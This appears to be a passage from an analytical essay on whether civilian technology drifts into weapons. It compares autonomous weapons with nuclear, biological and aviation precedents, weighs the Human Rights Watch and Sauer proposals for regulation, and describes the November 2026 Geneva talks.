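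Two of the suspected routes from civilian to military nuclear technology also appear in this story. The civilian institutes gave the weapons programme cover, since a fermenter for vaccines looks much like a fermenter for anthrax. Civilian science may also have helped create demand for the weapons. According to former insiders, the molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the country's leaders that new genetic methods offered both better weapons and a way to revive Soviet biology. This resembles a slippery slope driven by scientists' interests, although the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, so its interest in them did not begin with biotechnology.

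The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so without Pasechnik and the defectors who followed him, the Soviet Union might still be listed as a case of successful restraint. Miller's figures could contain similar errors, because a country that hid its weapons programme well would look like one that never had a programme. The problem is more serious for autonomy, since a secret programme to remove the operator from a drone would not need fermenters or a secret city.

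### Examples that people forget

People often cite these four technologies because states showed restraint or signed a treaty. These cases are therefore a poor guide to how often civilian technologies become accepted weapons. Governments rarely negotiate a ban on something nobody wants to use, and people don't remember a weapon that armies adopted without controversy as the result of a slippery slope.

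Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 civilian technologies could each have produced a new kind of weapon, and that armies adopted 30 of these weapons and rejected ten. Suppose also that treaties cover eight of the rejected weapons and two of the adopted ones. Anyone who studies only the weapons covered by treaties will find that armies rejected 80% of them, although armies rejected only 25% of all 40.

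Barbed wire is an example from the forgotten group. American farmers bought it in the 1870s to control cattle, and by 1915 armies were laying it across Europe. Aviation is a more telling example because it did have a ban. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. They renewed the promise in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia stayed out. In 1911, eight years after the Wright brothers' first flight, an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya. The ban came early, as the ban on blinding lasers did, and drew a clear legal line, but it failed because aircraft proved too useful.

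Human Rights Watch lists poison gas, biological and chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers as precedents for a ban on autonomous weapons, but omits the Hague declaration. The precedents show that a ban is possible, which some critics deny, but not how likely one is to work. Miller's method of counting every reactor state, including the uneventful ones, better protects against this selection bias. Nobody seems to have made an equivalent list of civilian technologies in general.

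### Which obstacles autonomy has

Five obstacles explain most of the restraint in these cases, and autonomy has them to very different degrees.

| Obstacle | Where it mattered | How far it applies to autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Nuclear weapons | Hardly at all |
| Low military value | Blinding lasers, gas | Not at all for armies facing jamming or short of soldiers |
| Clear legal line | Blinding lasers, chemical weapons | Partly; the forbidden act is clear, but the weapon is hard to tell apart |
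| Inspection | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Very little |
| Moral aversion | Chemical and biological weapons | Strong in opinion polls, with little visible effect on armies |

The plainest difference between autonomy and nuclear technology is in materials. An autonomous weapon needs sensors and a computer, but Sauer points out that the autonomy itself is mostly software, which people can copy for almost nothing and steal over a network. He prefers the word "diffusion" to "proliferation" because autonomy spreads from many sources, whereas nuclear technology spread from a few. He uses armed drones as a rough indicator of how fast autonomous weapons might spread. By about 2020, groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah had armed drones, as did 38 countries, about four times the number with nuclear weapons.

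A target-recognition program doesn't need chips anywhere near as rare as enriched uranium, because it can run on the small computers already found in Russian drones. The most advanced chips could in principle be the scarce material, since few companies make them.

Blinding lasers had little military value, but autonomy has a lot. Autonomous weapons can resist jamming and react faster, and Sauer mentions that one person could run dozens or hundreds of them. Supporters also hope that machines without fear or anger will commit fewer atrocities. Sauer adds that landmines and cluster munitions, which many states gave up, had specific uses that other weapons could partly replace, whereas armies see autonomy as useful nearly everywhere. Under the earlier decision rule, V is high for many buyers, so a ban would have to make N very high too.

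Inspectors can count missiles and measure enriched uranium, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it chooses its own targets. A software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous. A treaty could require states to keep records of each attack, but an inspector would have to trust that the records were complete. The best evidence so far has come from wreckage, as with the V2U and the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia. Investigators of chemical attacks also work from samples taken afterwards, but drone wreckage can be harder to analyse than sarin residue because its data may be encrypted.

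Many people have a moral aversion to autonomous weapons. In surveys that Sauer cites from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, opposition across the countries surveyed rose from 56% in 2016 to 61% in 2018, and people objected mainly to machines deciding who dies. In Russia 60% were opposed. Seven years later Russia was apparently using the V2U, so public opposition did not restrain a government that was at war and does not have to answer to its voters. The Campaign commissioned the surveys itself, and other polls find weaker opposition when the question mentions defence or a rival's weapons.

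Autonomy therefore lacks most of what restrained the other technologies. It resembles early aviation more than lasers, because its military value is high, the civilian technology is cheap and improving, and the strongest armies do not want a prohibition. But armies can use most of the technology without taking the disputed step of letting a weapon choose its own targets. A drone that navigates by itself and follows a target a person has chosen is already valuable, whereas a bomber is useless without bombs. This may make the disputed step less urgent for armies that can keep a link to the pilot.

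### A ban that leaves civilian research alone

Some critics of a treaty banning autonomous weapons worry that it would stop useful work on technology such as self-driving cars. Human Rights Watch replies that a ban would cover only machines that select and fire on targets without meaningful human control. It would forbid research aimed at technology that only such weapons could use, or that a developer explicitly intended for them. Governments could not order an autonomous weapon or convert civilian autonomous technology into one, but carmakers, universities and hobbyists could continue their work. Remotely controlled armed drones would stay legal.

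The chemical treaty shows that this kind of law can work, since it restricts purposes rather than chlorine itself. But if civilian autonomy creates momentum toward weapon autonomy, the proposed ban would leave the source of that momentum in place and try to block only the last step. A state could legally build cheap drones, train software to recognise tanks, and connect the two under an operator's control. It would then need only one update to have a banned weapon. By contrast, a country with a nuclear power industry typically still has to enrich or reprocess material to make a bomb, which takes time and may attract attention.

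Human Rights Watch accepts that its ban on development would be narrow. It expects much of the benefit to come from stigma, which might influence even states that refuse to join. It opposes rules that would allow the weapons in some places and forbid them in others, because armies stretch such permissions. Supporters of cluster munitions argued that armies could lawfully fire them at a target in an empty desert, but armies used them in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This is a slippery slope from one use of a weapon to another. Human Rights Watch argues for an early ban because states find it hard to give up something they have already paid for.

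Sauer shares the aim but thinks banning a category of weapon is the wrong way to write the law. Arms control has usually defined an object, such as a landmine, and then counted or prohibited it. Almost any weapon can be given autonomous functions, so a list of features will fail to separate autonomous weapons from others. He proposes a duty to keep human control over the choice of targets and the use of force, with the degree of control depending on the situation. A frigate's crew could let its defences fire by themselves at incoming missiles for a short time at sea, but a person would have to approve every shot from a tank gun in a city. Sauer thinks the main consideration is which targets the machine may attack, and firing at missiles raises no humanitarian concern.

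Human Rights Watch argues that definitions need not come first, because treaty negotiators usually settle them last. The negotiators of the landmine, cluster-munition and blinding-laser agreements all agreed on their aims first. But they were defining objects or a designer's purpose. Under Sauer's standard, a commander would have to judge how much control is enough in each situation, and two honest commanders could disagree. This flexibility makes the standard easier for governments to accept but makes violations harder to prove.

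Sauer thinks regulation is feasible because major powers have their own reasons to want it. If machines on both sides react to each other faster than people can follow, a mistake could turn into a war that neither government chose. Chinese military writers call this danger the "battlefield singularity". Sauer also expected public pressure and media attention to give states a strong incentive to produce results at the treaty's 2021 review conference, but by late 2026 they had still not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

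### Geneva, November 2026

The talks take place under the same convention that produced the blinding-laser protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set a deadline of 2026 for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) published a working paper on what a treaty should contain. Before the November meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin.

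On 21 November the member states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that some would see the glass as half empty. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement.

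The consensus rule cannot fully explain the weak result, because the blinding-laser protocol passed under the same rule. In 1995 the major military powers were willing to give up blinding lasers, whereas in 2026 some of them were building or buying autonomous weapons or wanted to keep the option. This comparison within one forum is some of the better evidence that military value decides whether a ban succeeds, although relations between the great powers were also much friendlier in 1995.

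The 100 or so countries that want binding rules could negotiate without the others. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008, after talks under the convention disappointed them, and many states joined the resulting treaties. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters hope that stigma restrains countries outside a treaty, and landmine production and trade did fall sharply, which gives them some encouragement. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and its members would have the software ready if they decided to leave.
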